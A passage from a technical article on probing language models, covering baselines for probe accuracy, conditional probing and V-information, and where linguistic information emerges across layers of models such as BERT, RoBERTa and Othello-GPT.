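| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

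Spelling alone predicts a surprising amount about places worldwide, and the probes clearly do better there but not for New York City. The floor's 95% confidence interval for the city runs from 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the larger model's score, and the smaller model's score lies below it. The larger model may only have made better use of the borough names and numbers in the strings, rather than forming the kind of detailed city map that Gurnee and Tegmark suggested large enough models could form. Their own data support this doubt. When they left a whole borough out of the probe's training, the larger model's average error there was 0.433, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

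A different floor also reduces the worldwide result. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used fastText and similar word vectors, which record which words appear near each other in a large corpus. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, close to Garg's spelling floor. Using a single vector for each place's whole Wikipedia entry raised this to 0.79. On the same places, Llama 2 7B scored 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude. With the entry vectors as the floor, the model recovers about half the headroom between 0.79 and a perfect score of 1.

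The spelling baseline shows what someone who knew nothing about the places could learn from their names, so anything the model remembers about a place counts in its favour. The entry vectors already contain much of what Wikipedia associates with each place, so they test whether the model's score requires anything more than those associations. As Barenholtz acknowledges, the entry vectors also have an advantage because each is already matched to the right place, whereas the model has to identify the place from its name.

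### The Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The model, Othello-GPT, never received the rules or the board, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while the best MLP probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

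Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes then reached 99.6%. The difference is again due to the XOR problem, since a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn.

Here the ceiling really is 1, since the moves determine the board. Garg's floor records who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignores flips. The headroom is therefore exactly what a predictor can gain by working out the flips. Garg trained new probes on the published model:

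| Labels and probe | Floor | Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Black or white, non-linear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine or yours, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Mine or yours, non-linear | 0.81 | 0.98 | 92% |

The 45% is probably far too low. Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square and acknowledges that this lowers the scores. If the same floor applies to the games that Li, Hopkins and colleagues used, their best MLP recovered more than 90%.

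The floor also depends on what information the researcher includes. With only the move number and the square's position, the floor is 0.62, and the linear black-or-white probe recovers 33% instead of falling short. Garg recommends reporting a series of floors, each using more information than the last, and choosing them before looking at the probe's scores.

A probe can score below the floor even when the model encodes the information, as the linear black-or-white probe shows. Its accuracy is no evidence that Othello-GPT keeps track of flips, yet almost the whole board can be recovered from the same network's vectors when the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead. The network also relies on this information. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the vectors to change a disc's owner, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors per position when checked against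 the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

### True statements and simulated users

Garg's other two cases concern language. Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, a classifier that counts words and character sequences does little better than chance, because the wording of a claim about a city's location doesn't show whether it is true. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the same classifier scores 0.97 to 0.99. In *eighty is larger than sixty*, "eighty is" makes the statement likely to be true and "than sixty" makes it more likely, so a weighted sum of such cues is nearly enough to classify the statements.

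Testing on a different dataset removes most of these cues. After training on the number statements, the text classifier scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes on Llama 2 13B and 70B scored 0.97. The probes must have found something the two kinds of statement share.

Transfer can also reverse a cue. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the correct answer for the same numbers is reversed. Garg doesn't compute a share when the floor is this far below chance. The 13B model's probe scored 0.07 on this test, so it had apparently learned which number was larger rather than which statement was true. The 70B model's probe scored 0.55.

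Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a Llama 2 chat model to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The probes they used to read these attributes were right 94% to 98% of the time. A classifier that used only the wording was right 92% to 98% of the time, and each of these probes was within the margin of error of the classifier's accuracy. The classifier left so little room for improvement that the share of it gained by the probes is almost meaningless. That share ranges from −24% for education to 27% for gender, although no probe differs from the classifier by more than about two points.

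GPT-3.5 and the Llama model wrote these conversations while playing users who had the attribute, so the text was bound to reveal it. The result doesn't show that the chat model lacks a representation of its user. A useful test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

### Setting a floor for grammar

Probes for grammar need the same care. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, on four sets of sentence pairs and measured how well single-word counts separate each set. The table gives the probes' average accuracy over all layers after 36,000 training steps. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, with a ceiling of 1.

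| Difference within each pair | Floor | Probe | Probe minus floor | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word (*betrayed*, *greeted*) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 71% |
| One positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 88% |
| Mild words that change an act's morality in context | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 38% |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 45% |

Grammar gains more over its floor than the morally loaded words do when the gain is measured by subtraction, but much less when it is measured by share. Subtraction measures how much the probe improved on the word counts, while the share measures how close it came to solving the task.

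The grammar floor may also be too low. Many of the ungrammatical sentences have two words in the wrong order, as in *She handed finished the report*, and single-word counts are the same for both orders. Given enough examples, a classifier that counted pairs of adjacent words could learn that *finished the* is suspicious after *handed*. The number of examples can matter a great deal, as it did for Lee and Kondor's toxic-comment text classifier, whose AUROC rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000.

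Reblitz-Richardson dealt with this problem for the third set by testing on new constructions, much as the truth probes were tested on new kinds of statement. The probe was trained on three ways of changing an act's morality and tested on a fourth, which shared almost none of the deciding words. On the fully trained model, the probe scored 0.848 and the word-count classifier 0.598.

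## Did a later layer add anything that an earlier layer lacked?

A researcher can show that a layer added something only by comparing it with an earlier layer of the same model. Hewitt and Liang found that accuracy and selectivity can rank the same two layers in opposite orders. They trained probes on ELMo's two contextual layers and on an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with selectivity in brackets.

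| Task and probe | Untrained | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 96.3 (20.6) | 97.2 (26.0) | 96.6 (31.4) |
| Tags, MLP | 97.1 (1.6) | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.0 (8.8) |
| Heads, bilinear | 79.9 (−4.3) | 89.7 (6.7) | 84.5 (6.2) |
| Heads, MLP | 86.5 (−9.0) | 92.5 (−1.0) | 89.5 (1.4) |

On parts of speech, layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2, which does about as well as a network with random weights, but layer 2 is clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective for every probe on both tasks, but in their table the bilinear probe is slightly less selective on layer 2.

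They suggest that the probes tag better from layer 1 because it is closer to the word embeddings, which makes words easier to recognise. The control scores confirm that words are easier to recognise there. Between layers 1 and 2, the linear probe's accuracy on random tags falls from 71.2% to 65.2%, ten times the drop in its accuracy on real tags.

Overall accuracy could hide an improvement in a later layer. Suppose 90% of the words in a text have their usual tag and 10% have another. A probe on layer 1 tags 99% of the first group and 80% of the second correctly, or 97.1% overall. A probe on layer 2 tags 97.8% and 85% correctly, or 96.5% overall. Layer 2 is better on the second group, where the tag depends on the sentence, but its overall accuracy is lower because the first group is nine times as large, so each point lost there cancels nine points gained on the second.

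Hewitt and Liang's results are also compatible with layer 2 being a little worse on both groups. Selectivity shows that words are harder to recognise from layer 2, but it doesn't measure how much the probes relied on recognising words when predicting real tags.

The problem also affects current models, where word identity doesn't become steadily harder to recover with depth. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the input token from its vector in models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, recovered somewhat, and then declined again near the top. The lemma scores that Li and Subramani measured on Llama 3 8B also recovered slightly after the middle before falling at the end. In such a model, a probe could tag better from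 a late layer than from a middle one simply because words are easier to recognise in the late layer.

### Subtracting the baseline or supplying it

Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing to remove this confusion. Let h be a word's representation at the layer under study, B the baseline (here the word's vector at layer 0), and Perf the score of a trained probe. The usual method, baselined probing, subtracts one score from another:

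baselined = Perf(h) − Perf(B)

Conditional probing gives the probe the baseline as well:

conditional = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here [B; h] is the vectors B and h joined end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that replaces h. The layer now only has to supply information that the baseline lacks.

If Perf is the negative of the cross-entropy, both scores estimate differences in V-entropy, the lowest cross-entropy that a probe family can approach:

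baselined = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | h)

conditional = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

The second quantity is the conditional V-information, written I_V(h → Y | B).

Suppose a label has two independent parts, one with four equally likely values (2 bits) and the other with two (1 bit). The baseline reveals only the 2-bit part, and the layer reveals only the 1-bit part. A linear probe can use both by giving each of the eight possible labels one score for matching the baseline and another for matching the layer, then adding the scores.

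| What the probe receives | Bits of uncertainty left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| Baseline | 1 |
| Layer | 2 |
| Baseline and layer | 0 |

Baselined probing gives 1 − 2 = −1 bit, so the layer appears less informative than the baseline. Conditional probing gives 1 − 0 = +1 bit, which is what the layer contributes. Hewitt and colleagues describe a linguistic version in which a layer encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. Because ambiguous words are fairly rare, this layer would appear under baselined probing to encode less about parts of speech than the word embeddings do.

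Subtracting one formula from the other shows how the two measures are related:

conditional − baselined = H_V(Y | h) − H_V(Y | B, h)

The right-hand side is what the baseline would add for a probe that already had the layer, which is the information that was accessible in the baseline but is no longer accessible in h. In the example, this is 2 bits. A researcher who runs both kinds of probing can therefore measure loss as well as gain.

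Like ordinary V-information, conditional V-information can't be negative if the family lets a probe ignore any of its inputs. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an MLP with a frozen random first layer doesn't allow this. That layer mixes the two vectors before any trained weights can separate them, so adding h could make the predictions worse.

The baseline does not have to be a layer. Garg notes that the floor in the headroom calculation has the same role as B, except that the researcher chooses what the floor contains to suit the scientific question.

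### ELMo's two layers again

Hewitt and colleagues applied both measures to ELMo with linear probes and English text, mostly from the annotated corpus OntoNotes. The five tasks were to identify coarse part-of-speech tags (17 categories), finer English tags, dependency labels, the names of people, places and other entities, and the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives the results in bits.

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
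|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditioning on layer 0 reduces layer 1's lead over layer 2 from 0.04 bits to 0.02 on coarse parts of speech, and from 0.04 to 0.01 on the finer tags. Hewitt and Liang's suspicion was therefore largely right, because much of the apparent difference between the layers was information that layer 0 already provided. But their selectivity scores had put layer 2 ahead, whereas layer 1 still leads after conditioning, by a small amount on both kinds of tag and a substantial one on dependency labels. Voita and Titov's codelengths were also shorter for layer 1.

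We can't tell from either measure whether layer 2 added anything to layer 1. Conditioning on layer 0 doesn't show whether the 0.20 bits in layer 2 are a subset of the 0.22 bits in layer 1, or whether layer 2 lost some of those bits and gained new information.

### RoBERTa's twelve layers

The two measures can diverge further in a deeper model. The next table covers RoBERTa, a 12-layer variant of BERT. Its figures, again in bits, are calculated from the cross-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report for each layer.

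| Property | Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | Baselined | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| | Conditional | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Dependency labels | Baselined | 0.641 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.722 |
| | Conditional | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.868 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | Baselined | 0.175 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.200 |
| | Conditional | 0.181 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.206 |
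| Sentiment | Baselined | −0.002 | 0.098 | 0.176 | 0.060 |
| | Conditional | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.177 | 0.076 |

Information about parts of speech peaks at layer 4 by the baselined measure, then falls by 0.044 bits by the top layer. The conditional measure falls by only 0.007 bits over the same layers. About five sixths of the decline is therefore information that layer 0, which represents the word alone, could have supplied. The information RoBERTa draws from context stays accessible almost to the end. Accuracy shows the same pattern. Probes that also received layer 0 tagged 97.7% of words correctly at every layer from 4 to 11, while probes on a single layer fell from 97.6% to 97.1%.

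Conditioning makes less difference on the other tasks. Information about dependency labels falls by 0.119 bits between layers 4 and 12 without conditioning and by 0.089 bits with it, so most of the decline is in information that layer 0 lacked. For named entities and sentiment, the curves with and without conditioning have nearly the same shape. Hewitt and colleagues' figures strongly support the claim that part-of-speech information survives to deeper layers than previously thought. The support is weaker for the other tasks, although the result is sometimes summarized as applying to linguistic information in general.

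Since the later layers still determine the sentence, what fades there is a linear probe's access to the information, not the information itself.

### Comparing each layer with the one before

A layer that merely passes on what it received can score well by either measure when the baseline is layer 0. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore replaced layer 0 with the previous layer. If h_i is the representation at layer i and Acc is a probe's accuracy, the two local measures are

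local baselined = Acc(h_i) − Acc(h_{i−1})

local conditional = Acc([h_i; h_{i−1}]) − Acc(h_{i−1})

Each local baselined score is the slope of the usual accuracy curve at that layer. The local scores up to a given layer add up to that layer's ordinary baselined score, because the accuracies in between cancel.

Local conditional scores don't add up in this way. If some information becomes inaccessible at layer 5 and accessible again at layer 6, layer 6's score includes it even though an earlier layer's score already did. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that this could happen in a transformer, because residual connections let information skip layers, and that large swings of this kind would make the local measures less meaningful.

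To compare tasks of different difficulty, they turn the local conditional scores into shares:

share of layer i = max(0, local conditional score of layer i) / sum of max(0, local conditional score) over all layers

The formula counts negative scores as zero, so the shares add up to 1 but don't reflect losses. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest measuring losses by running the comparison in reverse, from each layer to the one before it. This requires no new probes, since subtracting the local baselined score from the local conditional one gives Acc([h_i; h_{i−1}]) − Acc(h_i), the accuracy gained by adding the previous layer to the current one.

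*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses the simpler of the two measures, the slope. It compares seven 18-layer models with different attention mechanisms on a retrieval task, and plots each layer's probe accuracy minus that of the layer before. The raw accuracy typically peaks in intermediate layers and then declines. The paper suggests that later layers mix the retrieved information into more abstract representations, which would make it harder for a simple classifier to separate. The slope alone can't test this explanation, because a layer that adds one useful feature while obscuring another may have a slope of zero. The local conditional score would show the added feature even when the slope is zero.

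### Where seven BERT models made their gains

Kunz and Kuhlmann probed separate 12-layer BERT models for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. For each language, they trained MLPs with 64 hidden units on 1,000 sentences from a treebank. They divided part-of-speech tagging into two tests, one on words with their most frequent tag and one on words with any other tag. The other two tasks were to predict the position of a word's head and of its head's head, relative to the word. The treebanks follow Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that attaches a preposition to its noun, so in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the head of *cabinet* is *keys*, and the head's head is *table*.

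The table gives the layer at which each measure was highest, averaged over the seven models.

| Task | Accuracy | Accuracy with layer 0 supplied | Local conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| Other tags | 6.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Head | 6.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Head's head | 6.7 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy peaks between the third and seventh layers on average, and supplying layer 0 moves the peak deeper, as it did in RoBERTa. The largest gains come in the first two or three layers. By the end of layer 3, the models had made 75.7% of their total gain on the most frequent tags, 76.5% on the other tags, 67.1% on heads and 61.5% on heads' heads. If all twelve layers had contributed equally, each figure would have been 25%.

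By the local measures, a word's less frequent tags seem to emerge in earlier layers than its most frequent tag, the opposite of what Kunz and Kuhlmann had expected. Layer 1 accounted for 35.4% of the gain on the less frequent tags and 23.5% of the gain on the most frequent ones, though the difference had almost disappeared by layer 3. A word's most frequent tag is easy to predict at layer 0, which leaves little to gain. The less frequent tags depend on neighbouring words, and layer 1 is the first layer that can use them.

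Kunz and Kuhlmann also found that the less frequent tags don't explain why the peak moves deeper when the probe receives layer 0. In most of the models, conditional accuracy fell more steeply in the later layers on these tags than on the most frequent tags. They present this as unexpected given Hewitt and colleagues' work, but something like it follows from the relation between the two measures. Supplying layer 0 restores whatever the later layer has lost from layer 0, and layer 0 encodes each word's usual tag best. It should therefore help most on the usual tags, whose peak did move furthest, from 3.6 to 7.3.

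Between neighbouring layers, conditioning changed the shares by an average of only 5.6 percentage points on the tagging tasks and 3.9 on the other two, much less than the average differences between tasks. Neighbouring layers are so similar that little information becomes inaccessible from one to the next. Small losses can still add up over twelve layers, which would explain why conditioning on layer 0 made a visible difference to RoBERTa's top layers.

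### Why the peak and the gain are in different places

The layer with the highest accuracy is the best place to read a property from, but the property became more accessible at the layer with the largest gain. These are the same layer only if the network develops the property entirely in one layer and then begins to lose it.

The table shows how much cross-entropy falls, in bits, from one RoBERTa layer to the next. The values are calculated from Hewitt and colleagues' single-layer probes.

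| Property | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.191 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.005 |
| Dependency labels | 0.641 | 0.151 | 0.041 | 0.008 | −0.005 | −0.013 | 0.005 |
| Named entities | 0.175 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| Sentiment | −0.002 | 0.015 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.022 |

Layer 1 contributed 76% of the 0.841 bits gained for dependency labels by layer 4, where RoBERTa peaks. Layer 4 itself contributed 0.008 bits, or about 1%, yet a researcher who looked only for the peak would report that RoBERTa represents dependency labels there. The peak is where small gains turn into small losses, and both may have little to do with how the network computes the property.

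Kunz and Kuhlmann compare this with a traditional language-processing pipeline, in which a tagger labels the words and a parser then uses the labels. People would say that tagging happens in the tagger, no matter how many later programs receive its output. If a language model works similarly (a question for the next section), the gains are better evidence of the order of its steps than the peaks are.

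The method doesn't always produce early gains. In the sentiment row, layer 1 adds nothing measurable, and most of the gain comes from layers 3 to 5. These probes average the vectors of a whole review sentence, so the words themselves already provide much of the evidence at layer 0.

A large gain at layer 1 also doesn't show that training produced it. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the most important features for their tasks are surprisingly shallow, because so much of the gain comes as soon as the model can use context. But an untrained layer can use context too. In Hewitt and Liang's results, an MLP probe tagged 97.1% of words correctly from an untrained network on top of ELMo's embeddings, and 97.3% from ELMo's trained first layer. The trained layer's advantage was much clearer for dependency heads, where a bilinear probe scored 89.7% on it and 79.9% on the untrained network. Kunz and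 Kuhlmann didn't compare their models with untrained layers, so their shares show where the gains occurred but not how much of the gains came from training.

### Credit for combining two vectors

Conditional probing can credit a layer with information that no probe could read from that layer alone. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, divide what two sources reveal about a third variable into four parts:

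I(Y; B, h) = shared + unique to B + unique to h + synergistic

The shared part is available from either source, and the synergistic part only from both together. Since I(Y; B) consists of the shared part and the part unique to B, subtracting it leaves

I(Y; h | B) = unique to h + synergistic

The XOR example is a case of pure synergy. If B contains one of the two bits and h contains the other, the layer would get a conditional score of 1 bit with an MLP probe, even though the probe did all the combining, and 0 bits with a linear probe.

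Linear probes don't remove the problem, though, and it can readily arise in the residual stream. Suppose the label y and one coordinate w of the previous layer are independent random bits. The next layer adds y to that coordinate, giving h = w + y. If h is 0 or 2, the label is certain. If h is 1, which happens half the time, the label could be 0 or 1, so a probe that reads h alone gains half a bit on average. A probe that also receives w can subtract it from h and gain the whole bit. Because the baseline w carries no information about the label by itself, half of the conditional score is unique to h and the other half is synergistic.

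The same subtraction is possible for whole layers. If a model normalises the input of each sublayer, as current models do, h_i − h_{i−1} is exactly what layer i's attention and feed-forward sublayers added to the stream. (This is only roughly true in BERT and RoBERTa, which rescale the sum after each addition.) A linear probe given both vectors can read this update directly, so the local conditional score measures what the layer added, even if the older contents of the stream make it hard to read afterwards. But the next layer receives only h_i, so the score can overstate what later layers can access.

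A researcher can guard against this by reporting the accuracy of h_i alone next to the conditional score. If the conditional score rises but the accuracy of h_i alone doesn't, either the layer has added some information and obscured other information, or the probe does better because it combines the two vectors.

### Wider inputs and small differences

Joining two vectors doubles the probe's input. For Kunz and Kuhlmann's MLPs on BERT's 768-coordinate vectors, this raises the number of weights in the first matrix from about 49,000 to 98,000, with only 1,000 training sentences to fit them. The larger probe may overfit, or it may just train differently. In their earlier work on ELMo, joining the layer-0 vector to a copy of itself changed which layer did better on small training sets.

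Hewitt and colleagues give both probes the same number of inputs by padding the baseline's input with a vector of zeros. But weights that multiply zeros don't affect the predictions, so the baseline probe still has only half as many useful weights. A stricter control would replace the zeros with the layer's vector for another, randomly chosen word. These vectors would have a realistic distribution but carry almost no information about the word being probed.

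Some published results show how large the errors are. A probe with two vectors can always ignore one of them, so by definition its V-entropy can't be higher than that of a probe with one. But Hewitt and colleagues sometimes measured a higher value for the probe with two. On sentiment at layer 4 of RoBERTa, its cross-entropy was 0.549 bits, compared with 0.545 for the probe with one vector. On named entities at layer 8, the figures were 0.171 and 0.168. The sentiment scores for ELMo's first layer, 0.18 baselined and 0.17 conditional, are inconsistent in the same way.

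Differences of a few thousandths of a bit are therefore too small to interpret. This doesn't affect the main result, since the two measures of part-of-speech information in RoBERTa differ by 0.044 bits at layer 12. But the exact position of a peak means almost nothing. Layers 2 to 5 are within 0.002 bits of one another on parts of speech, so any of them might be the peak if the experiment were repeated.

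Shares are even more fragile, because counting negative scores as zero turns random errors into gains. Suppose layer 1 gains 4 points of accuracy and the other eleven layers gain nothing, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. With negative scores counted as zero, those eleven layers appear to gain an average of 0.2 points each, or 2.2 points in total, and layer 1's share falls from 100% to about 65%. This may partly explain why the first layer's share is so much smaller in the BERT models than in RoBERTa, although the studies also differ in their probes, scores and amounts of data.

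Kunz and Kuhlmann averaged each accuracy over ten training runs, which reduces errors from training but not those from a limited test set. Their results still varied widely between models. The table gives the percentage of the total gain made by the end of layer 3.

| Language | Most frequent tag | Other tags | Head | Head's head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 87 | 70 | 79 | 81 |
| English | 83 | 75 | 79 | 57 |
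| Finnish | 76 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| German | 47 | 75 | 69 | 52 |
| Hebrew | 97 | 90 | 27 | 51 |
| Swedish | 58 | 89 | 78 | 67 |
| Turkish | 80 | 52 | 64 | 54 |

All but two of the 28 figures are above 50%, so gains are fairly consistently concentrated in the early layers, but the order of the tasks varies by language. The less frequent tags emerged earlier than the most frequent ones in Finnish, German and Swedish but later in the other four languages. The figures for the most frequent tags average 76% but range from 47% to 97%. In Hebrew, the first three layers accounted for nearly all of the gain on the most frequent tags but barely a quarter of the gain on heads.

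Grammar may contribute to these differences, but the seven models also had different training texts and, in some cases, different training procedures. Kunz and Kuhlmann consider it impossible to separate these causes with so few models. They propose training models in parallel and keeping everything except the language as constant as possible.

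## Do grammar and meaning sit in different layers?

Many researchers accept that BERT represents the words themselves in its bottom layers, grammar in the middle and meaning at the top. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, traced this view to two studies from 2019 and found the evidence in both inconclusive.

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) compared BERT with traditional language-processing programs. These programs tag each word, parse the sentence, find names, work out who did what to whom (semantic role labelling) and then decide which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference).

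### How BERT came to resemble a pipeline

Tenney and colleagues trained edge probes on eight tasks. They used the 24-layer BERT and gave each probe a weighted sum of its layers:

h_i = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_i^(ℓ)

The weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to 1, and γ rescales the weighted sum. Training fits the weights and γ together with the probe. The centre of gravity, Σ ℓ s_ℓ, is the average layer number, weighted by s_ℓ.

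Their second measure is cumulative. One probe reads layer 0, the next a mix of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the whole stack. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in the score when layer ℓ joins the mix, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

with both sums starting at layer 1. This leaves out the cases that a probe can already solve at layer 0, such as 89% of part-of-speech tags. Each Δ_ℓ resembles a conditional gain, except that the probe receives the layers added together instead of side by side.

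Both measures put the main tasks in the order of a pipeline: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Individual sentences often departed from this order. In *he smoked toronto in the playoffs*, the probes first labelled *toronto* a place, and changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing that was smoked.

However, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the largest weights were in layers 9 to 20. A property can become accessible in early layers and still be easiest to read in later ones, as with the gains and peaks in RoBERTa. The weights also reflect only the probe's training data. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out that they therefore don't measure how important a layer is for unseen data.

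### What an average layer hides

Suppose task A gains 8 points at layer 1 and 2 points at layer 20, while task B gains 5 points at layer 4 and 5 at layer 5. The expected layer is (8 × 1 + 2 × 20) / 10 = 4.8 for A and 4.5 for B. Task A comes later by this measure, although most of its gain came before any of B's. A task with equal gains at all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, which would suggest that the task is located halfway up the network.

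Niu and colleagues call averaging layer numbers a statistical fallacy because the numbers only give an order. That seems too strong, since layers are also steps in a computation and can be counted. But the average can't distinguish a late task from a spread-out one, and Tenney and colleagues had themselves found that semantic tasks were spread across nearly all the layers. Niu and colleagues computed how well several measures match the pipeline order across the eight tasks:

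| Measure | Correlation with the pipeline order |
|---|---|
| Expected layer | 0.933 |
| Concentration of the gains in a few layers | −0.869 |
| Centre of gravity of the weights | 0.319 |

The expected layer fits the pipeline very well, but the concentration of the gains fits it almost as well. The order may therefore reflect how widely each task's gains are spread. The centre of gravity is not reliably related to the pipeline (p = 0.44), probably because the comparison now includes three tasks from outside the original five-step order, two of which have nearly uniform weights.

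Niu and colleagues also ranked each task's 24 gains by size and compared the ranking with the order of the layers, a method that avoids averaging. Coreference came third by this measure, ahead of phrases and semantic roles. Every task's largest gain came within the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it came at layer 1.

The other 2019 study, by Jawahar and colleagues, probed each layer of the 12-layer BERT separately on ten tasks. The best layers were 3 and 4 for the two surface tasks (sentence length and word content); 6, 7 and 9 for the three syntactic tasks; and 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12 for the five semantic tasks. The surface tasks had earlier best layers than the rest, but the syntactic and semantic tasks overlapped. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.596 between the best layers and the three levels of the map, and 0.269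 without the surface tasks.

Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns how much attention to give each token and each layer for a given sentence. Over 20 random seeds, τ was 0.503 with all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. Attention weights are an imperfect sign of where information is, and the 600 results per task include 30 training stages from each run, so they aren't all independent. Still, in both the GridLoc results and the single-layer scores, layers separate surface tasks from the rest but do not separate syntax from semantics.

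The labels are doubtful too. Two of the "semantic" tasks test for verb tense and subject number, which are matters of inflection. Conversely, *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* argues that work on syntactic probing conflates syntax with semantics. In *the dog chased the ball*, for example, a probe could predict the subject from what dogs and balls usually do. Layer differences between such tasks are therefore weak evidence about which layers encode grammar and which encode meaning.

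### Layer weights and the length of vectors

Suppose two layers contribute equally to a mix, but the second layer's vectors are nine times as long as the first's. The weights must then be 0.9 and 0.1, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. Someone who read the weights as a measure of information would conclude that the first layer contains nearly all of it.

In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) found this problem in XLNet, a relative of BERT that learns to predict words in shuffled orders. XLNet's layer-0 vectors are much shorter than those of its other layers. An earlier study had concluded from the weights that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference, but that layer's large weight may only have compensated for its short vectors. BERT's vectors have similar lengths in all layers, so Tenney and colleagues' weights are less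 distorted.

Layer weights could be much more misleading in some newer models. Li and Subramani found coordinates of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama 3 8B were around 30 to 40. Rescaling all vectors to the same length before mixing them reduces the problem.

For their main results, Fayyaz and colleagues trained probes on each layer separately instead of mixing layers, and measured the online codelength on five tasks, from dependency labels to coreference. They compared the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, which learns to detect words that another network has replaced. In all three models, the labels took the fewest bits to encode somewhere in the middle layers and more towards the top. But XLNet concentrated the information in earlier layers than BERT did, and ELECTRA in later ones.

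BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA had overall scores within one point on dependency labels, so models that perform about equally well can hold the same information at different depths. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training objective causes this difference in depth. The top layers of BERT and XLNet have to recover particular words, which may push out other information, whereas ELECTRA needs context up to its last layer to classify whether a word belongs in the text.

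### Lemmas and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani's study also covers much newer models, in six languages. They tested 19 models on English. For each of Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish, they used multilingual models from the Qwen2.5 and mT5 families and a small model trained only on that language. Linear probes' accuracy on inflection was above 90% at most depths in every language except Turkish, where it was around 80% to 90%. Lemma accuracy usually fell with depth, furthest in Turkish, from about 95% to 25%.

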